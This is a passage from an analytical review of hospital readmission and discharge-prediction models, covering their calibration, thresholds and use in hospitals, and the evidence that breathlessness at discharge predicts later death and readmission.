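Hwang and colleagues conclude that Epic's model had poor discrimination and calibration and that the other two were acceptable. Their verdict on discrimination rests on a rule of thumb that sets the threshold at 0.7, which Epic's model missed by 0.008. Their verdict on calibration is hard to accept when deciding whether a patient can safely go home, because an overstated risk may lead to unnecessary follow-up calls, whereas an understated one, such as "0.5%", gives the doctor false comfort. SQLape's estimates were too low partly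 because its developers designed it to predict only avoidable readmissions, while the Swiss study counted all urgent ones.

Poor calibration can also cancel the benefit of good ranking. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted chance and the outcome, counting a readmission as 1 and no readmission as 0, so lower is better. Epic's model scored 0.0484, almost the same as the 0.0485 that would result from predicting 5.1% for every patient. LACE+ and SQLape did only slightly better, at 0.0474 and 0.0473.

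A hospital can correct much of this error without rebuilding the model. In Lucerne, subtracting 0.542 from every patient's log odds corrected for the Epic model's general overstatement of risk. This lowers a prediction of 4.4% to 2.6%, much closer to the 2.2% readmission rate among patients with scores near 4.4%.

The researchers also examined scores that Epic's own software had produced for 7,071 patients in late 2019. The AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.677, depending on the day and hour of the score. Only the scores from the day of admission were significantly worse than those from the morning of discharge, so waiting until the last day did little to improve the predictions.

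LACE+ and Epic's model were developed without data from Lucerne. SQLape was developed partly with Lucerne data, so its test was closer to a temporal validation, which uses later patients from the same hospital. The study also missed readmissions to other hospitals, which make up about a tenth of all Swiss readmissions, and counted patients who died at home as not readmitted. More low-scoring patients therefore had bad outcomes than the study reported.

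### A thousand discharges

Real figures from the Swiss study can replace the invented table in the first section. Hwang and colleagues divided Epic's scores at 5.1%, 10.2% and 15.3%, which are one, two and three times the hospital's readmission rate. With a threshold of 10.2%, 18,007 patients count as low risk. Of these, 2.2% of the 5,009 in the lowest band and 3.8% of the 12,998 in the next returned, about 604 people in total. The table scales the results for all three thresholds to 1,000 discharges, of which 51 led to a return. The percentages come from the unrounded counts.

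| Threshold | Low risk, returned | Low risk, did not return | High risk, returned | High risk, did not return | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | 5 | 212 | 46 | 737 | 91% | 22% |
| 10.2% | 26 | 753 | 25 | 196 | 49% | 79% |
| 15.3% | 39 | 889 | 12 | 60 | 24% | 94% |

At the middle threshold, 26 of the 779 patients labelled low risk were readmitted, about one in 30. They made up half of all readmitted patients. In the low-risk group, 97% stayed out of hospital, compared with 95% of all patients. The 97% figure is high mainly because readmission was rare in Lucerne, where the average patient was 51 and the wards included children's and gynaecology services.

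A low-risk label is much less reassuring where more patients come back. In Lucerne, the odds of a return were about a third lower for patients labelled low risk than for patients overall. If the same were true of American heart failure patients, 23% of whom return, those labelled low risk would still have a 16% chance of coming back. This is only an illustration, because a fixed threshold of 10.2% would probably label fewer heart failure patients low risk and flag more of those who return. Only testing the model on such patients would give the actual figures.

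Lowering the threshold from 15.3% to 5.1% cuts the number of missed patients from 39 to 5, but it raises the number of high-risk labels from 72 to 783, far more patients than most hospitals could telephone. A hospital that sets its threshold by how many calls its nurses can make also determines how many patients who will be readmitted are labelled low-risk. This may be a sensible way to ration calls, but it gives a doctor no reason to treat every patient below the threshold as safe to discharge.

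Software defaults can make the problem worse. Programs often predict readmission only when its estimated chance is at least 50%, and few patients have a risk that high. In *Deployment Aware 30 Day Readmission Prediction*, the model missed 510 patients who were readmitted when the threshold was 50%, compared with 90 when it was 12%.

Another common method is to choose the threshold with the highest product of sensitivity and specificity. *Analysis of Clinical Criteria for Discharge Among Patients Hospitalized for COVID-19* used this method to set a threshold of 7.8%. Of the 13,883 patients below it, 4.1% (about 570) died or were readmitted within 30 days. They made up about a third of all patients who did. The method does not account for how much harm each kind of error does, such as a needless phone call or a death at home.

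The same COVID-19 model shows how easy it is to overlook poor calibration at the low end. Its AUROC was 0.73, and predicted and observed risks agreed closely across most of the range. In the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted risk, the model predicted that 1.1% would die or come back, but 2.1% did, nearly twice as many. That gap of one percentage point is hard to see on a graph that runs up to 24%.

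A score's label matters too. Epic's developers recommended calling patients "no risk" if they scored below the hospital's average readmission rate. When Hwang and colleagues applied that category to all three models, it covered 22% of patients under Epic's model, 80% under SQLape and 85% under LACE+. More than half of the patients who were readmitted had been in the "no risk" group under SQLape, and about 60% under LACE+.

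### What the reviews of 2025 and 2026 found

Lucerne's AUROCs are typical. Selmer, Berthelsen and colleagues, in *Identifying risk prediction models and predictors for hospital readmission*, pooled results for patients with medical conditions and got an AUROC of 0.71. For Epic's readmission model, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled five studies with 145,595 patients and got 0.70, a little below the 0.73 Epic had reported from one site.

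Newer methods have improved on older ones only modestly. Sharda and colleagues put the AUROC of traditional regression models at 0.63 to 0.65, and Ghosh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which machine learning raised it by an average of 0.03.

For the 72-year-old, the low 0.60s is a more realistic expectation of a heart failure model than the median of 0.82 reported in a recent review. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning Models for Heart Failure Readmission* (Alnomasy, Pangket and colleagues, 2025) covers 22 studies and gives a range of 0.70 to 0.99 for the main type of model, with the 0.82 median for 30-day readmission. That range can't be right, because the same review describes two American studies of 30-day readmission that reached only 0.62 to 0.64. The large studies covered by Sharda and colleagues support the lower figures. In 303,233 heart failure admissions from a national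 database, a neural network reached 0.64 and regression 0.60, and a model for 51,550 Medicare patients also reached 0.60. Alnomasy and colleagues also observe that models tested on broader or external groups of patients tended to be less accurate.

In *AI/ML driven prediction of COPD exacerbations and readmissions*, Niraula, Upreti and colleagues (2025) found a pooled AUROC of 0.73 for predicting readmission. They count only four of their 13 studies as externally validated, and none of those predicted readmission. The study of the only model described as predicting 30-day readmission included 195 patients.

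A COPD score can be inaccurate at a new hospital even if it includes a symptom. *Advanced machine learning models for prediction of readmission and mortality risks* reports that the CODEX index, which has breathlessness as one of its four inputs, reached an AUROC of only 0.587 in a Japanese hospital. Two models that the researchers developed from the hospital's own records reached 0.75 and 0.77.

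A pooled average also hides how much results differ between hospitals. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of machine learning-based prediction models for readmission risk*, which covers hip and knee replacement, gives an average of 0.76 but a 95% prediction interval of 0.38 to 0.94, the range in which a new study's result would be expected to fall. So a hospital adopting such a model could get results anywhere from worse than guessing to excellent.

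Reviewers also judge the risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in a study have distorted its results. Common flaws are too few readmissions for the number of inputs, poor handling of missing data and no correction for overfitting. Selmer and colleagues rated most of their studies at high risk, and Niraula and colleagues rated 69% of theirs at moderate to serious risk. In the review of Epic's tools, three of the five readmission studies raised significant concerns. Alnomasy and colleagues were more lenient, rating 13 of 17 heart failure studies at low risk, although they complain that external validation is rare.

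Calibration gets the least attention. The reviews of heart failure and COPD models included AUROC, accuracy, sensitivity and similar measures, but not calibration results, so they cannot show what share of these models have been checked for whether about 5% of patients with a predicted risk of 5% are readmitted. Even basic results can be missing. In *Predicting 30-Day Readmission After Stroke*, five of the 20 studies had no extractable performance figures.

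### What to check before staff see a score

A hospital should start with a silent trial of the exact version it plans to use, saving the scores at the hour when doctors would read them. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists what such a trial should measure, including how often data are missing, how long the software takes to produce a result, and how often patients are of a kind it was not built for. Most of the list applies equally to readmission scores. According to *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, a silent trial can also detect calibration drift, which the hospital will have to keep watching for after launch.

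The results should include counts as well as an AUROC. For the lowest-scoring tenth of patients, the hospital needs to know how many returns the model predicted and how many happened. For each threshold it is considering, it needs a table like the one for Lucerne, built from its own discharges. That table should include deaths after discharge and returns to other hospitals, even if the hospital has to get the data from insurers or death registers. If the model is badly calibrated at low scores, the hospital should correct the scores and test them again on new patients, or show no percentage.

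A score can work across a hospital but fail in one group of patients, so overall results are not enough. *Electronic health record-based readmission risk model performance* examined Epic's scores in 467 admissions of patients who went home on intravenous antibiotics. A fifth had an unplanned readmission, and the score was almost useless for predicting which ones. Their average score at discharge was 17.2, against 16.8 for those who did not come back, and the median was 15 in both groups.

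The hospital should therefore ask for separate results for heart failure and COPD, including how many patients labeled low-risk returned or died. The main obstacle is the small number of cases. Hwang and colleagues calculated that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires about 500 patients who returned. At a readmission rate of 23%, that means about 2,200 heart failure discharges, or more than five years of data for a hospital with 400 a year. With only 100 returns, the margin of error is about ten points either way. Smaller hospitals can pool their results with others that use the same model. Until a hospital has enough cases, it should not give a heart failure patient's low score a label that suggests safety.

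## Putting the score into hospital work

After testing a model, a hospital has to decide who will see the score, when, and what they should do about it. Most hospitals that have published their methods wrote instructions on how to handle high scores but much less on how to handle low ones.

### From a colour on a list to a phone call

At Duke, case managers arrange what a patient will need after leaving, such as home nursing, equipment and transport. The hospitals expected general medicine doctors to talk to the case manager about every patient whose Epic score was red. Gallagher and colleagues list four actions that could follow: a referral to intensive case management after discharge, a clinic visit within seven days, a pharmacist's check of the patient's medicines, and a call from an off-site phone centre within 48 hours.

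In practice, the score had only a limited influence on this work. At Duke's main hospital, staff arranged some kind of help in 66% of general medicine stays. The average score was 22.5 in those stays and 19.3, just below the red threshold of 21, in the rest. Transport was the most common form of help, provided in 48% of stays, and case managers arrange it as part of ordinary discharge planning. The readmission rate stayed level through 2018 and 2019. Gallagher and colleagues did not compare it with the rate before the launch, so their figures don't show whether the score prevented any readmissions.

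When RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, introduced Epic's model, it gave each profession its own tasks, none of which involves choosing the day the patient leaves. According to its *SBAR*, a notice to staff, doctors should check the patient's written discharge instructions and make sure that follow-up appointments are in place. Pharmacists concentrate on the medication histories of high-risk patients. Nurses assess social needs and teach patients about their diagnosis and medicines. For high-risk patients, case managers confirm that home care will start within 48 hours, and another team books clinic visits and phones the patients within a day or two of discharge.

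### The San Francisco programme

Staff at Zuckerberg San Francisco General began their programme without a model, by looking into why heart failure patients kept coming back. They found that social problems had an outsized effect, that treatment varied between doctors, and that clinical teams struggled to tell which patients were at highest risk. Patients who also used methamphetamine were among those most likely to return.

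For six months, one inpatient service tried a paper checklist and a group called the Heart Team. The checklist required staff to remove all excess fluid before discharge, choose medicines with the patient's social circumstances in mind, and arrange primary care and cardiology visits within seven days. The Heart Team combined heart failure experts, primary care doctors, and specialists in addiction, palliative care and social medicine. The results were promising, but the paper checklist did not fit into doctors' work on the computer, and the Heart Team had to find its patients by word of mouth.

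According to Lucas Zier, the physician who led the work, the hospital moved to Epic's record system in 2019 (*Replicating Readmission Reduction Success in the Safety Net*, Healthcare Innovation, 2025). Staff then rebuilt the checklist as an interactive tool inside the record. If a patient screens positive for methamphetamine, for example, the tool prompts a referral to the addiction team.

The tool also displays the readmission score from Epic's model, a random forest with 70 inputs. A high score prompts the doctor to mark the cardiology referral as high priority, which moves the patient up the clinic's queue. The Heart Team sees the scores of all the hospital's heart failure patients on a dashboard, so it can plan care for those at high risk now. Previously, it looked for patients who had already been admitted many times.

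The model's many false alarms did little harm, because every heart failure patient is referred to the heart failure clinic and the label changes only the referral's priority. This also limits the harm from a score that is too low. In San Francisco, the 72-year-old would go through the same checklist as every other heart failure patient, including fluid removal, and the low score would affect only their priority for follow-up.

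Doctors and other staff used the tool for 56% to 75% of heart failure inpatients, but they responded to some of the hospital's other computer alerts less than 1% of the time. *Reducing Readmissions in the Safety Net Through AI and Automation* describes how the developers redesigned the tool in workshops with its users and still hold monthly in-person training sessions.

Readmissions fell from 27.9% to 23.9%, a steeper fall than at five other Californian hospitals that treat patients regardless of ability to pay. Before the programme, the odds of readmission were 58% higher than at those hospitals. Afterwards, they fell by about 9% a year relative to them. An excess of readmissions among Black patients disappeared by 2022. The hospital spent $1 million developing the tool and kept $7.2 million in performance payments that it might otherwise have lost.

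Mortality fell too, which makes it less likely that readmissions fell because more patients were dying at home. The hazard ratio was 0.82, so at any given time after discharge the risk of death was about 18% lower than in the three years before the programme. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 0.99, so the true reduction could be very small. Zier told Healthcare Innovation that mortality had also improved compared with the other hospitals. But the study had death records only for San Francisco, so a wider improvement in heart failure treatment could explain some of the change.

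The study could not measure how much the model contributed. However, the hospital first met its readmission targets in 2018, a year before it had Epic's software, so the model cannot explain that early success. The researchers recommend that hospitals start with automated checklists of this kind, which are simpler than AI and, in their view, very effective.

In August 2024, the hospital replaced Epic's model with its own, which uses boosted trees and 49 inputs. These include patients' social circumstances, which Epic's model left out. The new model has the same AUROC, but a larger share of the patients it flags are readmitted. All the published outcomes date from before the change.

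### Programmes with and without a benefit

Readmissions also fell at a regional Mayo Clinic hospital in La Crosse, Wisconsin, after it introduced a model. From autumn 2018, software from Jvion produced a report early each morning on every high-risk patient, listing risk factors and recommendations such as a physiotherapy referral or a plan for monitoring weight. Staff put a purple dot beside the patient's name on the ward whiteboard and discussed the recommendations at a short daily team meeting. Over six months, 8.1% of patients were readmitted, compared with 11.4% in the same months a year earlier. At three similar hospitals without the software, the rate fell from 9.3% to 8.8%.

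Staff complained that the recommendations were much the same for very different patients, so any benefit probably came from singling out patients for the team to discuss. Readmissions fell from 43% to 34% among high-risk patients and rose from 5.0% to 6.1% among low-risk patients, though the rise could be chance (p = 0.08). The size of the improvement is uncertain because these figures are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 8.1%. The software labelled about a quarter of patients high risk during the pilot, so the rates in the two groups imply an overall rate of about 13%.

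Parkland Memorial Hospital in Dallas had used a similar approach earlier. Its software ranked heart failure patients by risk every day, and staff concentrated their services, most of which already existed, on a smaller group of these patients. Readmissions fell in a controlled before-and-after study, according to HealthExec's *Study: EMR-based risk stratification can reduce heart failure readmissions*.

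Even a weak ranking can make follow-up more efficient. In *Operational Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Targeted Intervention System Design in Healthcare*, Wong, Khan and colleagues (2026) simulated follow-up calls to patients with diabetes. Calling the 10% to 20% of patients with the highest scores achieved 25% to 40% of the possible reduction in readmissions, at least twice what would be expected from calling the same number of patients at random. But most of the possible reduction was among patients who would get no call.

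Randomised trials have been less encouraging. *Scaling Care Coordination Through Digital Engagement* (2024) covers a Wisconsin health network that allocated follow-up by Epic score. Nurses typically telephoned medium- and high-risk patients one to three times a week, while low-risk patients, with scores of 10 or less, got no such calls. The network then offered all three groups an app with automated check-ins, one region at a time. After adjusting for the date and for differences between patients, the app made no significant difference to readmissions in any group. In the low-risk group, 4.2% of patients offered the app were readmitted, compared with 4.1% of those not offered it.

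Only 350 of the 2,755 patients offered the app signed up, so the trial provides little evidence about follow-up that patients use. It also tested the app, not the score. Under the network's original rules, however, a low score could harm a patient at both discharge and follow-up. If a doctor sent a breathless patient home partly because of a low score, the same score might also mean that no nurse telephoned to ask about the patient's breathing.

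More intensive support has not clearly worked either. *Transitional care for the highest risk patients* reports a Singapore trial among patients at very high risk. Of those who received extra support, 28.5% were readmitted, compared with 33.4% of the others, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

Kaiser Permanente, which runs both insurance plans and hospitals, offers a month of follow-up calls to patients in Northern California with higher predicted risks. *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* reports that 80,424 of the 411,507 patients discharged after the programme began were in this higher-risk group. In 2022, Kaiser extended the calls to some patients with a predicted risk below 25%. It used a second model to choose those most likely to benefit, then randomly assigned 9,959 of them to receive the calls or the usual care.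 The readmission rate was 7.7% in the group assigned to calls and 8.2% in the group assigned to usual care, a difference that could easily be chance. Kaiser had good reason to try a second model because, as Po and colleagues point out, a ranking by risk does not show who will benefit from a particular kind of help.

These trials tested the help that patients received. To find out whether the score itself is useful, researchers have to show it to some doctors and hide it from others. The REVEAL-HF trial did something close to this with a score for heart failure prognosis. AJMC's *Heart Failure Prognosis Not Improved by Risk Score Prediction* (2022) reports that the scores did not reduce hospital admissions or deaths, or improve doctors' decisions.

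Wake Forest University's *Validation and Implementation Design of an Epic Systems 30-day Unplanned Readmission Risk* was a more direct test. Researchers randomly chose which clinicians would see Epic's readmission score, along with a link to follow-up services if the score exceeded 20%. The trial registry lists the study as completed, with 68 participants, but gives no results.

Programmes based on electronic records seem to reduce readmissions on average. *Electronic Health Record Interventions to Reduce Risk of Hospital Readmissions* pooled 116 randomised trials and found a 17% lower risk of readmission within 30 days. The reviewers could not tell which components were responsible, so the result is not evidence that risk scores contributed.

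### Tools that predict who will leave within 48 hours

Some hospitals also use a different kind of model, which estimates the chance that a patient will be discharged in the next 24, 48 or 72 hours. Staff use these predictions to plan beds and to arrange transport or home care early. According to *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning*, these models typically use current vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and medicines, and those covering whole hospitals have reached AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.86.

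A discharge model predicts what staff will do. Developers train it on past discharges, so it learns when doctors usually send similar patients home, including any tendency to send some home too early. One model reached an AUROC of 0.92 partly by using data on how often staff updated, viewed or printed a patient's notes. Printing notes may be a good sign that someone is preparing a discharge, but it isn't evidence of the patient's condition, such as whether they can breathe comfortably.

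*Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2023) describes how Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut introduced such a tool in seven hospitals. Each morning, the software shows a green alert for patients who are likely to leave soon and a red one for those whose risk of dying is high or rising. The data date from midnight and reach staff at about 8 a.m., so they don't include anything that happens in between.

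At the main hospital, a green alert at first required a predicted chance of discharge of at least 50% within 24 or 48 hours. About 70% of the patients with an alert left within 48 hours, and the alerts covered 60% of all discharges in that time. After three months, the medical team asked for more potential discharges, so the developers lowered the thresholds to 25% for the next 24 hours and 40% for the next 48. The alerts then covered 75% of discharges, but only 62% of the patients with an alert left within 48 hours. A patient with a predicted 60% chance of still being in hospital two days later could now have a green alert.

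The predictions were more accurate than the expected discharge dates that ward teams enter each day. Depending on the hospital, 41% to 60% of patients whom doctors expected to leave within 48 hours did so. When the alert also predicted that they would leave in that time, 67% to 72% did. But an expected date is often a rough planning entry, so the comparison does not measure how well doctors judge a patient's fitness to leave.

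In early 2023, the average stay was 4.98 days in 15 units that used the tool fully, down from 5.10 a year earlier. In 12 units that did not yet use it fully, the average rose from 5.40 to 5.85. Na and colleagues estimate from the trends since 2021 that the tool shortened stays by 0.67 days. They project a financial gain of $55 million to $72 million a year, and the higher figure applies if new patients fill all the freed beds.

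The evidence on safety is much weaker. Na and colleagues looked at discharges in early 2022, before the hospitals put the models into routine use. Patients who would have had a green alert were about three percentage points less likely to be readmitted within 30 days, but doctors had generally decided on those discharges without seeing an alert. The result suggests that a discharge is safer when the doctor's decision and the model's prediction match independently. It does not show that discharging a patient because of the alert is safe, and Na and colleagues report no readmission rates for the period after the launch.

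A model's prediction may be more useful as a warning against discharge than as a reason for it. *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU* compares a model's predictions with doctors' decisions over 1,986 patient-days in intensive care. Patients whom doctors discharged when the model predicted they would stay had about twice the risk of a bad outcome within 72 hours as patients it classed as ready. On 187 patient-days, the model predicted discharge but doctors kept the patient in intensive care, so nobody can check whether discharge would have been safe.

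Dunn, Schmer and Truong, in *Assessing an Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Discharge Prediction Tool*, observed how staff on two medical wards at a large city hospital used a 48-hour tool. They followed 170 patients who were predicted to leave. Case managers used the tool for 95.9% of these patients, and teams discussed discharge planning for 97.3%. But when clinicians commented on a prediction, they agreed with it only 53% of the time. They may have been more likely to comment when they disagreed, so overall agreement could be higher.

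In interviews, staff said they knew little about the tool, doubted its accuracy or did not understand how it worked. Hospitalists, the doctors who specialise in inpatient care, were among those who used it least. Case managers were therefore planning discharges around predictions that the doctors often doubted or ignored. Early planning does no harm if the team is willing to cancel the transport when a patient turns out to be unwell.

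### From allocating follow-up to releasing a bed

A score meant for allocating phone calls can become a reason to discharge a patient and free a bed, even if nobody changes the software or decides to use the score that way. The score's colour is on the patient list long before the day of discharge. When beds are short, the team searches that list for patients who could leave, and a patient marked green for low risk looks like a good candidate.

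The colour makes this easier, because green suggests that it is safe to go. Its actual meaning varies from one hospital to another.

| Hospitals | Type of tool | What green means |
|---|---|---|
| Duke | Readmission score | A score below 14, in roughly the lower half of patients |
| RWJBarnabas | Readmission score | A score of 15 to 22, with about one in four patients readmitted |
| Hartford HealthCare, main hospital | Discharge prediction | More than a 25% chance of leaving within 24 hours, or 40% within 48 hours |

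The RWJBarnabas figure may cover everyone with a score of 15 or more, in which case it overstates the risk for green patients. None of the three definitions includes a judgement that the patient is fit to go home. On a ward with both types of tool, the 72-year-old could have two green labels. Both would come from the same electronic record and may rely on many of the same entries, so they would not be independent reasons for discharge.

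Hospitals also have strong reasons to shorten stays. Corewell Health (2024), a health system based in Michigan, tells its teams to consider how well a patient is likely to do after discharge "while not losing sight of Length of Stay". These aims can conflict. In a study of 32,811 hospital visits, 9.0% of patients who left when fewer than 95% of beds were occupied had an unplanned readmission within 30 days, compared with 10.8% of those who left when occupancy was between 100% and 105%. The difference remained after statistical adjustment, although sicker patients may account for some of it.

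Developers have also proposed using predictions to support discharge decisions. Na and colleagues suggest that Hartford's green alerts could help staff screen for readmission risk and discharge patients with more confidence. Staff would then be using a planning tool to clear patients for discharge, and the supporting readmission data come from before the alerts could influence anyone.

Sperber, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool*, give the best account of what happened to a readmission score after several years. They held workshops at Duke's main hospital with case managers, therapists and junior doctors. Use of the Epic score had declined, and many staff did not know it existed. Training had lapsed as staff left and the COVID-19 pandemic took priority. Some case managers no longer needed the score's red label because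 they had learned which patients to ask more questions about.

Staff could see how long a patient stayed, but they rarely found out whether a phone call had prevented a readmission. One doctor said the only scores worth the time were those that "directly affect our decision-making in that exact moment". A score that determines who gets a call next week does not meet that test, but it would if doctors read it as showing whether the patient can leave today.

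Sperber and colleagues report no case of staff using a low score to justify a discharge, but their workshops were about why people had stopped using the tool for high-risk patients. None of the other deployment studies counted such cases either, so nobody knows how often they happen. They may be rare at hospitals like Duke, where many staff ignore the score. The risk is probably greater with 48-hour tools, which case managers consult for nearly every patient and which are about discharge from the start.

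A hospital could look for the effect in its own records. At Duke, for example, a patient with a score of 13 is coded green and one with a score of 14 is coded yellow, although their predicted risks are almost the same. Researchers could compare many such patients, using their scores from a fixed morning of the stay. If the green patients went home sooner, the colour itself would be the likely reason. Researchers could then compare later deaths and readmissions in the two groups to see whether leaving sooner had harmed the green patients.

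## Examining the patient before discharge: what shortness of breath and vital signs predict

The 72-year-old with the low-risk label gets short of breath walking across a room. Neither LACE nor the HOSPITAL score includes this symptom, so the doctor has to decide how much it matters. In the larger studies, patients who left hospital short of breath or with abnormal vital signs died more often afterwards than other patients did. The link with readmission is weaker and less consistent.

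### What shortness of breath may signal

Shortness of breath has many causes, and some arise during the hospital stay. *Prevalence and Predictive Value of Dyspnea Ratings in Hospitalized Patients* (Stevens, Baker and colleagues, 2016) describes the main mechanisms. Heart failure, emphysema, anaemia and blood clots in the lungs interfere with the body's oxygen supply, and heart failure also raises the pressure in the lungs' blood vessels. In asthma and COPD, narrowed airways make breathing harder. A patient admitted with one of these conditions can also catch pneumonia in hospital or develop a clot after days in bed.

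In a heart failure patient, the first suspicion is remaining fluid. According to *Subclinical Congestion Evaluated by Point of Care Ultrasound (POCUS) at Discharge*, treatment fails to clear the fluid completely in up to half of hospital stays for acute heart failure. The paper also cites a finding that about 40% of patients have remaining fluid that only ultrasound reveals. Clear-sounding lungs and ankles without swelling are therefore weak evidence that the fluid is gone.

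Patients who are short of breath are also more likely to be anxious or depressed. Vicent, Nuñez Olarte and colleagues (2017), in *Degree of dyspnoea at admission and discharge in patients with heart failure*, questioned 258 patients with heart failure or lung disease as they left a Madrid hospital. Almost a quarter still rated their shortness of breath at 5 or more out of 10. About 70% of these patients reported anxiety or depression, compared with 37% of the others. It is hard to tell which comes first, because low mood may make breathing feel worse and struggling to breathe can cause low mood. Doctors should therefore check for fluid, infection and clots before attributing the symptom to anxiety.

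A patient can also be short of breath for several reasons at once. *Acute breathlessness as a cause of hospitalisation in Malawi* gives one-year outcomes for 307 patients admitted with shortness of breath. The numbers with heart failure, anaemia, pneumonia and tuberculosis add up to 447, so many patients had at least two of these conditions. The share who died within a year ranged from 47% of those with tuberculosis to 69% of those with heart failure. Death rates would be different in a richer country, but the overlap is a reason to keep looking for other causes after finding a plausible one.

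### Rating it from 0 to 10

Since April 2013, nurses on the medical and surgical wards of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston have asked every patient about shortness of breath at least once a shift. *Routine dyspnea assessment and documentation* (Baker, DeSanto-Madeya and Banzett, 2017) describes the procedure, which uses a scale from 0 (no discomfort) to 10 (unbearable), with the words "mild", "moderate" and "severe" in between. Most nurses start by asking whether the patient is short of breath. If the answer is no, they usually write down 0 without asking for a number. The assessment takes less than a minute.

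Nurses also watch for fast breathing, difficulty speaking, flared nostrils, restlessness, and use of extra muscles to breathe. About half of those surveyed said they relied on such signs when a patient looked more uncomfortable than the rating suggested. One nurse described the opposite case, in which patients seemed to be resting easily but, when asked, said they had been short of breath for two days.

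A rating taken in bed can miss shortness of breath on exertion. Nurses told Baker and colleagues that a patient might report a 3 at rest and an 8 on getting up to walk. In their 2016 pilot studies, Stevens and colleagues asked patients about exertion as well as rest. Among patients who had recently become short of breath during minimal activity, such as undressing, 17% later died in hospital, went to intensive care or needed the emergency response team. The figure was 8% for patients who became short of breath only with strenuous effort. These events were also more common among patients who gave ratings of 4 or more at rest than among those who gave lower ratings (17% against 11%), but that difference could be due to chance.

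Patients' ratings of their breathlessness depend on what they are asked. In *Is 'better' enough?*, Morélot-Panzini, Nemlaghi and colleagues (2025) assessed 70 patients on a Paris respiratory ward on the day of discharge. When nurses asked about breathing at that moment, 22% gave a rating of 3 or more. When researchers asked the same patients about their worst episode of the day, at rest or during a small effort such as dressing, 70% did. The two scales differed, which may explain part of the gap. Patients can also keep their ratings down by moving less, as Vicent and colleagues point out. A 0 on the 72-year-old's chart would therefore be compatible with what the doctor saw.

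### Why the oxygen reading can be normal

A pulse oximeter, the clip on a patient's finger, estimates the share of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen, but it does not measure how hard the patient is working to keep that share up. National Jewish Health's *Dyspnea (Shortness of Breath)*, a guide for patients, notes that a person can feel short of breath with a reading of 93%. Someone with stiff, wet lungs may keep the reading steady by breathing faster and harder, and that effort is uncomfortable.

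A patient with anaemia can have a normal oximeter reading even though their blood carries less oxygen than usual. At a reading of 98%, blood with 7 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre carries about half as much oxygen as blood with 14. A patient's reading may also be good only because they are receiving extra oxygen through a nasal tube.

Exertion can reveal a problem that a resting measurement misses. *The TUG-10 test detects exertional desaturation in patients with interstitial lung disease* covers 20 people with diseases that inflame or scar the lungs. They stood up from a chair, walked a few steps and sat down again, ten times in a row. This took less than 90 seconds on average, but their oxygen saturation fell from about 96% to 89%. A six-minute walk produced a similar fall. The study was small, and heart failure patients may respond differently, but a ward could do a test like this in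 almost any corridor.

### The Boston study of 9,785 admissions

*Patient-reported dyspnoea predicts six-fold increased hospital mortality* (Stevens, Schwartzstein and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies to examine shortness of breath on the day of discharge. It analysed 9,785 admissions outside intensive care, using the Boston nurses' routine ratings. Patients reported shortness of breath on arrival in 18% of admissions and developed it later in another 10%.

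Compared with patients without shortness of breath, those who developed it after admission had six times the odds of dying in hospital (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 8.5). In a hypothetical group where 1% of patients without shortness of breath died, an odds ratio of 6 would mean that 5.7% of those who developed it died. The result may partly reflect patients who were already deteriorating when a nurse first recorded the symptom. In the 2016 pilot, the emergency team sometimes arrived before the first routine record of worse breathing.

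The figures for patients who survived to go home matter more for a discharge decision. In the two years after discharge, patients who had reported shortness of breath had 50% higher mortality than those who had not. For patients who were short of breath on the day they left, the hazard ratio for death was 2.6 (2.1 to 3.2). Higher ratings of breathlessness also predicted more deaths.

Nurses recorded pain the same way as shortness of breath. Patients reported pain in 72% of admissions, but it had no significant link with mortality, so the result for shortness of breath is unlikely to mean only that sicker patients complain more.

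The study does not show that discharging patients too early caused the extra deaths. Patients with advanced lung disease or cancer may be short of breath on the day of discharge however long they stay, and may die within two years whatever the doctor decides. Stevens and colleagues suggest that shortness of breath at discharge may call for more attention and outpatient follow-up, and their data support this suggestion.

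Studies of other groups also link more severe breathlessness to a higher risk of death. *Breathlessness Predicts Mortality in Adults*, a review of pooled studies, found a 43% higher risk of death among adults with shortness of breath. The increase ranged from 26% for grade 1 on a common scale to 155% for grade 4, the most severe. In *Dyspnea as a marker of prognosis in immunocompromised patients*, which covers much sicker people with weakened immune systems and failing lungs, each additional point on the 0 to 10 scale was associated with 19% higher odds of dying in hospital.

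### Conflicting results on readmission

It is less clear whether shortness of breath at discharge predicts readmission. In *Severe Dyspnea Is an Independent Predictor of Readmission or Death*, Dupuis-Lozeron, Soccal and colleagues (2018) followed 50 COPD patients in Geneva who had survived respiratory failure in intensive care. They graded the patients at discharge on the New York Heart Association scale, which runs from I (no symptoms in ordinary activity) to IV (symptoms at rest). Within about three months, 12 of the 20 patients in classes III and IV (60%) had died or been readmitted, compared with 8 of the 28 in classes I and II (29%). After adjustment for age, weight, lung function and heart failure, the hazard ratio was 2.7.

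The Paris study found no such link. Morélot-Panzini and colleagues followed their 70 patients for 90 days, during which 16 had an unplanned readmission and seven died. Patients with worse ratings at discharge were no more likely to die or be readmitted, and neither were those whose breathing had not improved during the stay. The researchers suggest that their sample was too small and too mixed to show a link, as it included patients with COPD, cancer, pneumonia, muscle-wasting diseases and several other conditions.

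That explanation is reasonable, since only 20 patients in Paris died or were readmitted, too few to reliably detect even a doubling of risk. But the Geneva result deserves similar caution, because it is based on almost the same number, 21, and its confidence interval runs from 1.06 to 6.93. The Geneva patients had also just been in intensive care, so the finding may not apply to patients on an ordinary ward.

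The Paris ward's discharge rules, which required normal vital signs, stable blood gases and a follow-up plan, may also have weakened the link. If doctors had already kept the patients with the most dangerous breathing problems in hospital, shortness of breath would predict less among those who left. The French result would then offer little reassurance about a patient nobody has examined.

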